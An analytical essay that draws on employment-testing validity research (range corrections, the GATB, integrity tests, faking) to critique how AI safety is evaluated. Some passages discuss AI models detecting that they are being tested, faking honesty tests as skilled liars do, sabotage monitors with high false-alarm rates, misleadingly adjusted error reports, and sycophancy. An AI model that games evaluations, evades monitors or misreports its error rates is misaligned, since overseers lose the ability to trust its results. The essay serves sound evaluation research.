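In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure general ability. They combined each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across models. For chat models, that combination captured about 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores. They then correlated the capability score with scores on safety benchmarks.

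"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, and used the word "safetywashing" for presenting general progress as progress on safety. MT-Bench, which grades conversations, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, had one of 0.62. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, which aim to measure the same skill, correlate at 0.82. These two benchmarks are easy to criticize as safety tests, however, because both reward helpful answers, and a cautious buyer would not accept either as proof of safety.

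The 2026 data support part of the charge. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts, but the average difference was only 0.04. Some of these correlations were negative, which makes sense for a test like WMDP, because a model that answers more biology questions correctly will usually also answer more questions about dangerous biology correctly.

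The newer study's larger addition is a second way for a safety test to fail. Ren and colleagues compared each safety benchmark with capability and acknowledged that a low correlation would not show that a benchmark was good. The newer study compared safety benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing, and many did not agree. The problem does not seem to be going away as models improve. The gap in agreement between capability and safety tests was 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for later ones. But the newest of the 53 models are well behind the current leaders, and the study left out tests with more than one exchange, so it does not cover agents.

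*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found similar disagreement among agent-safety benchmarks. It ran three of them on 18 models, and the median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. It also showed that results from a small group of models can be misleading. Two of the safety measures had a correlation of −0.64 across the first seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation across all 18 was 0.02.

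### A certificate with one word on it

Desai and colleagues do not take the weak agreement as proof that the safety tests are bad, because a word such as "bias" may cover several traits that have no reason to occur together. Their example is the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It combines five signs that need not be correlated, and nobody thinks this makes it a bad score. Campbell and Fiske had already written in 1959 that when two measures of a trait disagree, one or both may be faulty, or the trait may not be a single thing.

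Correlations alone can't show which explanation is right, but reading the tests helps. One of the measures in *Safety, or Just Capability?* scores whether an agent avoids carrying out harmful tasks, and another scores whether a model recognizes harmless behavior as harmless. A model could easily be good at one and bad at the other, so weak agreement between them doesn't mean either test is flawed. When two tests of gender bias disagree, it is more likely that at least one is flawed, because both are supposed to measure the same trait.

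*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) also found evidence that some of these traits belong together. Behaviors such as honesty and resisting manipulation formed a general factor, so models that did well on one tended to do well on the others. If that is right, "aligned" might describe something real. But behaviors scored within one evaluation may share a method, so this factor could be ambiguous in the same way as the one in the tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge. Measuring the same behaviors with different kinds of test and different graders would help resolve this.

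Passing scores on bad tests don't support a certificate that says "safe", and adding more tests of the same quality won't help. Averaging can hide the problem. For example, HELM Safety averages five benchmarks into one number, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes that people commonly read this number as a measure of a model's safety. The paper argues that an auditor should first ask whether even one of the five, HarmBench, measures a trait that exists.

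If "safe" covers several traits, the tests may be fine, but the certificate needs to change. The developer should certify each trait separately, for example that the model refuses to help build weapons, that it answers ordinary medical questions and that it does not reveal personal data. The developer could still use "safe" as a name for the whole list, as doctors use the Apgar score to summarize a newborn's heart rate, color and other signs. But it would have to justify what is on the list and how much each part counts, because a good result on one part may not make up for a failure on another.

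Certifying a model as "honest" claims more than listing its tested behaviors, because buyers will expect honesty in situations that nobody has tested. To justify the word, a developer would need to show that very different tests of honesty agree across many models. One test might use questions whose answers the evaluator has confirmed the model knows, and another might compare an agent's reports with the logs of its work. The results would also have to differ from measures of capability and refusal. *Pressure Reveals Character* cites one encouraging result, that honesty scores on the MASK benchmark do not correlate with general capability. If the tests disagree, the developer should certify only the conduct it has observed, such as reporting failed tests in coding work.

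A developer can't do this study with one new model, but Desai and colleagues released their data, so the makers of a new honesty test could run their test on some of the same models and compare the results. Outsiders can check such work properly only if developers publish the answers to individual questions as well as the averages, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues. The paper's archive already holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

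The Guidelines' requirement for a criterion study still makes sense for AI, since several honesty tests could agree perfectly only because the models detect that all of them are tests.

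## When evidence from one setting counts in another

A sound criterion study is expensive, so anyone who has one wants to reuse it. An AI developer that has shown that a test predicts how one model behaves in one product would like to rely on that test for the next model and the next product. Employers also wanted to reuse their studies, but for decades industrial psychologists told them they couldn't, because most believed that a test's validity depended on details of each workplace that nobody could identify in advance. A test that worked for clerks at one insurance company might fail for clerks at another, so each employer had to run its own study.

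The evidence seemed to support this. When researchers gave similar tests to people in similar jobs at different companies, some found a significant correlation between test scores and job performance, and others did not.

### How small studies disagree by chance

Suppose a test correlates 0.25 with supervisors' ratings at every company in the country, and each company studies 68 employees. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a relationship that really exists. For a correlation r and n people, the calculation starts with

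z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] × √(n − 3)

which comes to 2.06 here. The results of such studies scatter around that value, measured in standard deviations from zero. A result has to exceed 1.96 to count as significant, so a study of this size detects the correlation only about 54% of the time.

If ten companies run the study, about five will conclude that the test works and five that it doesn't, even though it works equally well at all ten. The chance that all ten agree is about 1 in 400. Most of the correlations they find will fall between 0.01 and 0.46, and a psychologist could spend years trying to explain this chance variation by differences between the companies. An employer would need about 123 people in the job to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation, and many employers have fewer.

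In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter proposed that the disagreements might not reflect real differences between workplaces. As Cascio and Aguinis (2005), in *Test Development and Use*, recount, they listed seven other possible reasons for the variation, the most important being sampling error, the luck of who happens to be in a small study. Their method, validity generalization, uses many studies together to support a test in a place where nobody has studied it. In outline:

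1. Collect the validity coefficients from studies of similar tests and jobs, and average them, giving larger studies more weight.
2. Calculate the variance of the coefficients, a measure of how much they differ.
3. Subtract the variance that chance alone would produce, which is about (1 − r̄²)²/(n − 1), where r̄ is the average coefficient and n the typical number of people in a study.
4. Look for other explanations of whatever variance remains, such as real differences between workplaces or ratings of uneven quality.

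Suppose 20 studies of 68 people each have an average coefficient of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.13. The variance is 0.0169, and chance would produce 0.0131, or 78% of it. The remainder corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the test probably has some value at nearly all of the workplaces studied.

This was a real advance, because it showed that a nonsignificant result from 68 people does not prove that a test doesn't work. But validity may still vary from one setting to another. Hough and Oswald's *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* cites research on tests of how medical students would handle situations with other people. The tests predicted performance at medical schools that emphasized patient care but not at schools that emphasized basic science.

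### Two corrections

Validity generalization also raised the average coefficient, by correcting for two ways in which a study can understate a test's value.

The first is an unreliable criterion. If two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, no test can predict either one's ratings very well. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability, r_yy:

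r_c = r / √r_yy

If two supervisors' ratings of the same workers correlate 0.52, an observed r of 0.25 becomes 0.25/√0.52, or about 0.35.

The second is restricted range. Among employees hired for their high scores, other influences on performance swamp the test. The usual correction is

R = U r_c / √[1 + r_c²(U² − 1)]

where U is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the employees in the study. If U is 1.5, the coefficient rises again, from 0.35 to about 0.48.

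Before the corrections, the test accounted for 6% of the variation in ratings. After both, it accounts for about 23% of the variation in an idealized measure of performance among all applicants. Nobody has observed a correlation of 0.48 in any group of workers, but the corrected figure can still be useful because an employer wants to know how well the test identifies good workers among the people who apply, not how well it matches one supervisor's opinion of those already hired. Cascio and Aguinis advise using the observed figure to judge how a particular test predicts a particular criterion, and the corrected one to study the relationship between the underlying traits. The formulas are not in dispute, but they require accurate values for reliability and range, which researchers have to assume when they don't have them.

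### A test for 12,000 jobs

The General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) was a set of ability tests that state employment offices used to guide job seekers and refer them to employers. By the early 1980s, the federal government had roughly 500 validity studies of it. In a 1983 report for the Labor Department, *Test Validation for 12,000 Jobs*, Hunter used validity generalization to extend the results to essentially every job in the American economy, though more than 95 percent of those jobs had never been studied. He grouped jobs mainly by complexity, estimated the test's validity for each group, and applied that estimate to every job in the group.

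Hunter had no data on how widely scores varied among applicants, so he pooled the workers from all the studies and used their standard deviation. It was about 50% larger than the typical standard deviation within one job, which gave a range ratio of 1.5. But scores probably vary more in a pool that includes both accountants and janitors than among people who apply to be accountants. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, reply that the assumption was reasonable for the GATB's original purpose, because laid-off people at an employment office probably resembled the whole work force. That defense is fair for employment offices, but it doesn't apply to an employer whose advertisement attracts only trained bookkeepers.

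Many offices began referring applicants in order of their scores. Because Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average, ranking by raw scores would have sharply reduced their referrals, so the offices converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's own racial or ethnic group. If white applicants average 0.8 standard deviations higher than Black applicants, a score at the white median becomes the 50th percentile for a white applicant and about the 79th for a Black applicant. In 1986 the Justice Department objected that this discriminated against white applicants, and the National Academy of Sciences undertook a review.

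In its 1989 report, the Academy's committee accepted that evidence could extend to jobs nobody had studied, but it did not accept Hunter's range correction and put the test's average validity at about 0.3. It also supported scoring within groups, and its reasoning depended on this modest figure. If a test correlates 0.3 with performance, a gap of 0.8 standard deviations in scores predicts a gap of only 0.24 in performance. Ranking everyone by raw score would therefore turn away capable Black workers more often than capable white ones.

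Congress took the other side in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which made it illegal to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer whose test has an adverse impact can still choose a different test.

### The correction that lasted until 2022

The committee's doubts about the range correction had surprisingly little effect. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of research on hiring methods gave cognitive ability tests a validity of 0.51, based on the GATB studies with Hunter's correction. The summary printed only corrected coefficients, so readers could not see how much the corrections had added. Murphy writes in *Interpreting validity evidence* that psychologists widely accepted the summary's main conclusions for almost 25 years. Some experts even thought the usual correction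 was too small. Le and Schmidt (2006) cited work showing that it seriously underestimated the GATB's validity.

In 2022 Paul Sackett and three colleagues argued that researchers had overapplied the range correction, and they cut the estimate for cognitive ability from 0.51 to 0.31. They explained their reasoning less technically a year later in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Information about the range of applicants' scores comes mostly from predictive studies. If the employer used the test to hire, the range may be much narrower among its employees than among its applicants. But about 80% of the studies in the collections they examined were concurrent, so the employees had usually been hired some other way and had taken the test later. Hiring by interview, for example, narrows the range of test scores only to the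 extent that interview results and test scores are correlated. The effect is large only if that correlation is above about 0.70 and the employer has hired no more than about one applicant in ten.

Researchers had nevertheless taken the average correction from the first kind of study and applied it to both. Sackett and colleagues dropped the correction wherever they saw no sound basis for estimating the range. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, became the best single predictor at 0.42. One reviewer of the 2022 paper asked why Sackett and colleagues hadn't published it 40 years earlier. Some practitioners were relieved because they had never matched the old figures in their own studies and had wondered what they were doing wrong.

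The strongest criticism is that making no correction is also an assumption. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, point out that employers often run concurrent studies of tests they already use for hiring. This can narrow the range of scores, as can firing weak employees and promoting strong ones. They fault Sackett's team for setting aside the standard deviations that the GATB manual gave for every sample. They also argue that a deliberately conservative estimate is biased.

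*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) adds that there is no compelling evidence of less range restriction in concurrent studies than in predictive ones, and quotes a 1984 review that found similar coefficients in both designs. *A reply to commentaries* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues) gives the rest of the quoted sentence, which says that coefficients were lower when the employer had used the test to select people. The averages for cognitive ability tests favor Sackett's argument, at 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where employers did not hire by the test, and 0.26 in predictive studies where they did.

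The reply also gives other estimates of the range. In *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, Salgado and Moscoso (2019) went back to hundreds of the original GATB reports and found a smaller ratio than Hunter's. Sackett's team then allowed for an earlier finding that applicants for one job vary about 10% less than the whole work force, and did the same with newer GATB studies of about 38,000 people. The table shows how much these choices change the result in the example above, with an observed correlation of 0.25 and a criterion reliability of 0.52.

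| Basis for the range ratio | U | Corrected validity |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter's pooled workers | 1.50 | 0.48 |
| Salgado and Moscoso's reanalysis | 1.30 | 0.43 |
| The same, with the 10% allowance | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| Newer GATB studies, with the 10% allowance | 1.06 | 0.36 |
| No range correction | 1.00 | 0.35 |

Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that the new ranking compares corrected figures for some hiring methods with uncorrected figures for others, which is a good reason to distrust the exact order. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, still support using the tests. Cucina and Hayes had already shown that the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance depends heavily on how performance is measured. In one set of older studies, cognitive ability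 correlated 0.27 with supervisors' ratings and 0.49 with hands-on tests of the work, after correction for unreliability but not for range restriction.

Newer data make a return to 0.51 unlikely, at least for supervisors' ratings and similar measures of overall performance. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combined 153 samples of 40,740 people in total, all from this century, and found an average validity of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, examined 649 coefficients from four periods and found that they declined steeply even before correction. They attribute the decline to education, which now sorts people before they apply and so makes applicants for the same job more alike. Range corrections were minimal in about three-quarters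 of recent cases. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) compared employees with applicants at two large financial institutions and found no significant difference in validity. Correcting the employees' results for range would probably have overstated how well the test predicted applicants' performance.

The 1989 committee and the 2022 paper arrived at nearly the same number, but in the 33 years between them the profession taught a much larger one. The error was hard to notice because the correction had become routine and the widely cited summary left out the uncorrected figures.

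AI developers can make the same mistake. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 2% of test tasks, and its developer reports a rate of 0.2% because it expects human reviewers to catch nine errors in ten. The 0.2% combines the measured 2% with an assumption about reviewers. A reader needs both numbers, the source of the "nine in ten", and the error rate if reviewers catch only half.

### What the Guidelines ask before an employer borrows evidence

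The *Uniform Guidelines* let an employer rely on a criterion study done elsewhere if the study meets the Guidelines' technical standards and clearly shows that the test is valid. Job analyses must also show that people in both jobs perform substantially the same major work behaviors, so a shared job title is not enough. There should also be a study of whether the test is fair to each group that makes up a significant part of the employer's labor market. The employer can't rely on the original study if something else about its setting probably affected the result.

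Evidence can also go out of date. Under the Guidelines, employers should consider changes in the job, the labor market and accepted validation methods, but there is no fixed expiry date. The Guidelines do not allow a test's reputation, its publisher's sales literature or the number of companies using it to substitute for evidence.

These conditions are hard to reconcile with validity generalization, which in its boldest form holds that differences between jobs hardly matter. Courts have followed the Guidelines when employers were careless. In *EEOC v. Atlas Paper Box Co.* (1989), a company defended its use of the Wonderlic, one of the tests from *Griggs*, with evidence from other workplaces. According to Cascio and Aguinis, its expert had not visited the company or read the studies he relied on. He said that general intelligence tests are always valid predictors, but could not support this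 at trial when asked about a firefighter applicant who used a wheelchair and had the highest score. The appeals court rejected the evidence, and one judge, writing separately, called Hunter's theory "totally unacceptable" as a matter of law.

That judge went too far, since a collection of good studies can be better evidence than one small local study. But Atlas had done no job analysis, so it could not show that the studies concerned jobs like its own. Cascio and Aguinis advise employers not to make validity generalization their only defense.

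### A new model, prompt, tool or group of users

An AI developer may want to apply earlier findings to a new case. These may be about a system, such as that an agent asks before deleting files, or about a test, such as that agents that pass it seldom delete files after release. Validity generalization concerns findings about tests. It gives no reason to assume that a finding about one model holds for its successor, which is in effect a different worker and needs to be tested itself.

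*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) offers a way to check whether two pieces of AI evidence fit together. An evaluator describes where the first study ends and where the second begins by the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Each mismatch between the two descriptions needs its own evidence. A shared phrase like "legal tasks" does not make two studies match, just as a shared title does not make two jobs match under the Guidelines.

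Some common changes to an AI product would affect the evidence in different ways:

- **A new model version** changes the object and the period. The developer has to run the test again. The old validation study still gives some support to the test itself if the new model came from similar training, but less if the training changed substantially.
- **A new system prompt**, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, can reverse a result without any change to the model. An agent that reliably asks permission may stop if a customer adds "finish every task without asking questions". Rerunning the same test with the new prompt would usually reveal this.
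- **A new tool** can change the work itself. A test of an agent that could only read email contains no occasion on which it might send a confidential file to the wrong person. Rerunning that test would not help, so the evaluator needs new tasks.
- **A new group of users** changes the population. Evidence from programmers, who often notice a false statement about code, may not hold for patients asking about a drug.

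Small differences between settings can have large effects. OpenAI found that mismatches between its simulated and real settings caused most of its largest forecasting errors. Evidence can also go out of date even when the developer changes nothing, because users find new uses for a system, so some safety cases have an expiry date.

Reynolds works through an invented example in which an Ontario law firm considers an AI research assistant. The underlying model scored high on a legal-reasoning benchmark, but the benchmark supplies the legal materials with each question, while the assistant has to find them. The firm therefore tests the whole process, including a lawyer's review of each memo. It accepts a use only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos have a substantive defect, and if none cites a source that can't be found.

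| Request and conditions | Defective memos after review | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses, ordinary search | 1 of 200 | Supported |
| Termination clauses, irrelevant cases added to the search results | 2 of 200 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary search | 18 of 200 | Rejected |
| Either request, after a model or database update | Not tested | Unresolved |

Both kinds of request involve employment law in the same office, with the same assistant and reviewers, but the firm can infer very little about one from success with the other. The second row shows that one more defect can change the conclusion. With two defects instead of one, the true rate could plausibly be 3.11%, just over the limit.

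The firm's study covers only one system, so it also can't confirm the benchmark by showing whether systems with higher scores produce better memos. It replaces the benchmark for this decision, and Reynolds thinks such direct evidence is often preferable. Real vendors have skipped this kind of direct testing. Reynolds cites a study of legal-research tools whose makers advertised them as free of invented content because they drew on genuine legal databases. Two of the tools hallucinated, producing false or unsupported statements, on more than 17% of queries.

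Combining two studies can also give the wrong answer even when they match on all five points. Suppose one study shows that systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and another shows that lawyers catch 90% of the defects in drafts from the same systems. Multiplying a system's predicted defect rate by the 10% that lawyers miss could still be wrong, because weak systems may mostly invent citations, which a lawyer catches easily, while strong systems mostly leave out an important case, which is hard to notice. The 90% is then an average that overstates how much review helps with the best systems. The developer that turned a 2% error rate into 0.2% would have made this mistake if it took its figure for reviewers from an older model with more obvious errors.

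Employers needed evidence from other settings largely because their own studies were too small. AI developers can usually test a new version directly, but they still need many models to validate the test itself. A study of 25 models, as many as in the questionnaire study described earlier, would detect a correlation of 0.25 less than a quarter of the time. Two such studies could easily produce opposite conclusions about a test that works equally well in both.

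Researchers could pool these studies as Schmidt and Hunter did. They would need to include models from many developers, since related models are not independent cases. They should also report how much the results vary. Structured interviews have an average validity of 0.42, but Sackett and colleagues estimate that validity ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings. They suggest that a cautious employer compare tests by the low end of each test's range, and a hospital choosing an AI system has even more reason to do so.

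## Tests of honesty and test takers who know what is wanted

The validation methods described so far work best when test takers can't choose their own scores, as when an applicant has to lift a 220-pound stretcher. On a test of honesty they often can, because the right answers are obvious and a thief can easily deny ever having stolen anything. They also have a reason to do so when a job may depend on their answers.

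For decades, employers have used integrity tests to identify applicants who are likely to steal or otherwise misbehave at work. These tests are the closest precedent for testing whether an AI system will misbehave. In both cases, the test taker may know which answers the tester wants. The misconduct is also rare and often concealed, so the tester may never learn whether a prediction was right.

### From lie detectors to questionnaires

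Employers once relied heavily on the polygraph, a machine that records a person's breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions. FindLaw cites an estimate of four million polygraph tests a year, most of them for hiring. The polygraph registers stress, which a nervous honest person also feels.

The U.S. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* prohibits most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie detector test. It exempts governments and makes narrower exceptions for security firms, drug companies and employers investigating a specific loss. An employer investigating a theft must reasonably suspect the employee it tests, and it can't fire that employee over the result without additional evidence.

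The Act defines a lie detector as a device, "whether mechanical or electrical", so it doesn't cover a list of questions on paper. Employers switched to written tests, and by 1990 about 6,000 organizations were giving up to 5 million of them a year, according to another estimate that FindLaw cites. Overt tests contain direct questions about dishonesty, such as whether taking small items home from work is stealing. Other tests have a disguised purpose, with questions such as how often applicants blush or whether they make their beds.

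The *Uniform Guidelines* put little pressure on employers to prove that these tests worked, because the available studies found no adverse impact by the four-fifths rule.

### What the tests predicted

A House committee asked Congress's Office of Technology Assessment whether integrity tests worked. The agency's report, *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), concluded that the research was insufficient to show that the tests reliably predicted dishonesty. Test publishers had done most of the research, and some of it was poor. One study of Salvation Army bell ringers treated differences in the money they collected as evidence of theft, although some ringers may simply have stood where people gave more. In another study, a company's inventory losses fell most in the first two months after it adopted a test, before new hires could have replaced many of its employees.

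The agency also found five better studies, in which employers hired people regardless of their scores and recorded whom they later caught stealing or doing something similarly dishonest. The largest followed 3,790 employees.

| Test result | Caught | Not caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 75 | 2,145 | 3.4% |
| Passed | 16 | 1,554 | 1.0% |

Employees who failed the test were more than three times as likely to be caught doing something wrong as those who passed, so the test was better than guessing. But 59% of the work force failed, and 97% of those who failed were never caught doing anything wrong. Jones, Arnold and Harris (1991) warned in *Integrity Testing* that the agency's review might mislead businesses and state legislatures.

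Two later reviews pooled far more data. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt combined 665 validity coefficients in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), using validity generalization methods that Schmidt had helped invent. They published the results in 1993 as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*. Their best-known estimate was a validity of 0.41 for predicting how supervisors would rate applicants who were later hired. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) included only the 104 studies that met professional standards, and its estimates were much lower.

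| Criterion | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance, all measures | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Misconduct, all measures | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Misconduct that people admitted | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Misconduct from other sources | 0.32 | 0.15 (employee records), 0.11 (other people's reports) |

The 1992 figures are corrected for restricted range and most of the 2012 figures are not, but this explains little of the difference. When Van Iddekinge and colleagues tried such a correction, their estimate for job performance rose only from 0.15 to 0.18. The choice of studies probably matters more. In *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012) objected that the newer review covered only part of the evidence and included scales that were not integrity tests. Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied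 in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* that, of the earlier review's studies they could obtain, only about 30% met their standards.

Studies by test publishers also found higher validity for job performance, averaging 0.27, compared with 0.12 in studies by other researchers. Ones and colleagues had found almost no difference between published and unpublished results, but that comparison could miss this gap, because a test publisher's results could be equally favorable in a journal article and an unpublished report.

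Even the favorable review found that the tests were poor at predicting theft. When researchers compared applicants' scores on overt tests with misconduct that other people later detected, the validity was 0.39 for misconduct in general but only 0.13 for theft. Ones and colleagues suspect that the tests measure broad conscientiousness rather than a tendency to steal. That might be enough for an employer worried about lateness and broken rules, but not for one whose main concern is theft.

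### Confessions and records

Both reviews found that the tests predicted the misconduct people admitted much better than the misconduct others recorded. One reason is that a study based on admissions compares two things people say about themselves, often on the same day. Among current employees, Ones and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.99 between overt test scores and admitted misconduct. No questionnaire predicts conduct that well, so the test and the admissions form probably contained almost the same questions.

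The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that admitting a theft is itself an honest act. Yet a thief who confesses on the form looks worse than one who lies. If applicants do answer candidly, the employer could skip the test and just ask them what they have stolen.

Records have the opposite fault, because they miss most concealed misconduct. Suppose that a share p of employees steal, that the employer catches a share d of the thieves, and that a thief's test score has no effect on the chance of getting caught. Then

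recorded correlation = true correlation × √[ d(1 − p) / (1 − dp) ]

If 10% of employees steal and the employer catches one thief in five, the correlation between stealing and being caught is about 0.43. A test that correlates 0.35 with theft would then correlate only about 0.15 with recorded theft, the same as Van Iddekinge and colleagues' estimate for employee records. So their low estimate doesn't prove that the tests are nearly useless, although it also covers misconduct such as absence, which is easier to record than theft.

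The assumption about getting caught may also be wrong. If the people who lie well on the test also hide their thefts well, the employer will mostly catch thieves who failed the test, and the test will look better than it is, however much data the employer collects about caught thieves.

An AI developer could repeat either mistake by asking a model whether it has misbehaved, or by counting the incidents that users report. For some kinds of misconduct, the developer can instead record every command an agent runs and every file it opens, and d for those actions can be close to 1. The record helps less with a lie about what the agent knew, which may leave no trace in the commands.

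### Most people who fail may be honest

Rare misconduct is hard to predict, even with a good test. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 applicants would steal, and that a test correctly identifies 80% of those who would steal and 80% of those who would not.

- Of the 50 thieves, the test flags 40.
- Of the 950 honest applicants, it flags 190.
- Of the 230 people flagged, 40 are thieves, or 17%.

The other 83% of flagged applicants would never have stolen anything. The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all applicants who would steal. If the base rate were 20%, half of the flagged applicants would be thieves, and if it were one in a thousand, about 0.4% would be.

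Ones and colleagues reply that low base rates do not make the test invalid, and that an employer with more applicants than jobs has to reject people anyway. The example supports them, because using the test is better for both the employer and honest applicants as a group. If the employer fills 500 jobs at random from all the applicants, it will hire about 25 thieves and turn away about 475 honest applicants. If it chooses at random from the 770 who passed, it will hire six or seven thieves and turn away about 457 honest applicants.

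An integrity test can still be terrible for particular people. An honest applicant who loses a random draw can try elsewhere with the same chance as anyone else. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that if integrity tests are reliable, an honest person who fails one will probably fail the next one too, and could have trouble finding work anywhere. Being labeled "dishonest" also does more harm than a low score in arithmetic. The test may therefore be a sensible way to choose among applicants but a very poor basis for calling any particular applicant a thief.

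The same arithmetic applies to software that monitors AI agents for sabotage. If one session in 10,000 involves sabotage and the monitor is right about 99% of sessions with sabotage and 99% of those without, only about 1% of its alarms will be real. That may be acceptable if someone can check an alarm in a minute by reading the log, but an alarm would be a bad reason to shut an agent down automatically in the middle of a hospital's work.

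A passing score can also seem to mean more than it does. In the hiring example, 98.7% of the people who pass are honest, but so are 95% of all applicants. Nobody knows the corresponding base rate for a new AI model. Only a few developers have trained models of this kind, and a new training method may make past models a poor guide. A developer can report how often its test detects models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, but it can't calculate the probability that a new model that passes is safe without assuming a base rate.

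### Faking and coaching

Faking means answering a test to make a good impression rather than truthfully. Coaching makes faking easier, since someone who has seen the test can tell the next applicant what to write. Employees who volunteer for a validation study have less reason to fake because they already have the job, particularly if the researchers promise not to show their answers to the boss. A study of volunteers can therefore overestimate how well a test will work on applicants. In Ones and colleagues' data, overt scores correlated 0.99 with admitted misconduct among employees but only 0.46 among applicants, who were probably less willing to admit misconduct.

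The damage from faking depends on who does it. If every applicant adds 10 points, the ranking and the validity coefficient don't change, although a pass mark based on candid employees' scores becomes too easy. If some people add 20 points and others none, for reasons unrelated to honesty, the scores become noisier and the coefficient falls. Faking does the most damage when thieves fake more than honest people do. In the example with 1,000 applicants, suppose coaching gets 30 more thieves past the test, so only 10 of the 50 fail, while 190 honest people still fail because they admit to small faults. Then 5% of the people who fail are thieves, the same as in the whole group, so the test is useless for identifying thieves.

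Psychologists disagree about how close real tests come to this. In *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts*, former editors of two leading journals and a coauthor concluded that faking on personality questionnaires is unavoidable (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007). They thought the larger problem was that the tests predicted job performance so weakly. *In support of personality assessment in organizational settings* (Ones and colleagues, 2007) replied that many of the tests have useful validity and that there is little evidence that faking ruins it.

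The data on integrity tests partly support each side. Applicants have more reason to fake than employees do, yet Ones and colleagues' 1992 review found that the tests predicted job performance better for applicants (a validity of 0.40) than for employees (0.29). The tests predicted misconduct less well for applicants (0.44) than for employees (0.54). A later review, *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, by Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, found that personality tests were consistently more valid when little depended on the result. Faking therefore probably weakens these tests but doesn't make them useless.

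But that conclusion is about averages. A validity coefficient mostly reflects ordinary applicants, so a few very skilled liars could pass every time without noticeably changing it. An employer filling 500 cashier jobs can tolerate a few such hires, but a developer releasing a single model has to worry that it might be one of these liars.

Some psychologists even welcome faking, because an applicant who can work out what an employer wants may have social skills the job needs. This argument makes some sense for a sales job, but it fails for an honesty test, because the skill that raises the score would also help a thief.

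### Asking a model about itself

The simplest AI version of an integrity test is to ask a model how it behaves. The study of 25 models described earlier found a gap between models' self-descriptions and their conduct. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, investigated when the two agree. They gave 11 models questionnaires about four behaviors and then tested those behaviors, either in the same conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers, or in a separate one.

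The researchers tested each model under 54 conditions, varying its standing instructions and the randomness of its answers, and checked whether its behavior changed along with its descriptions of itself. The correlations below are averages across models.

| Behavior | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
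| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Sycophancy is a tendency to go along with other people even when they are wrong. Models' statements about it matched their behavior reasonably well within one conversation but not at all across two. Their statements were fairly stable (0.59 from one kind of session to the other), but their behavior was not (−0.02). The questionnaire itself seems to have influenced what the models did next. Asking a cashier about honesty just before she counts the drawer might similarly influence her, and would reveal little about what she does on other days.

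Models' self-reports of honesty mostly carried over to a new conversation. But this test measured how models express and revise their confidence in an answer, not whether they lie. The result also came largely from a minority of models. When Kocielnik and colleagues combined the behaviors, only two of the 11 models still showed a clear positive correlation in separate conversations. For one large model, Qwen 235B, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

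On implicit bias, models gave more stereotyped answers when they expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes, and this also held in separate conversations. An evaluator who relied on the questionnaire for certification would therefore have preferred the conditions that produced more stereotyped answers.

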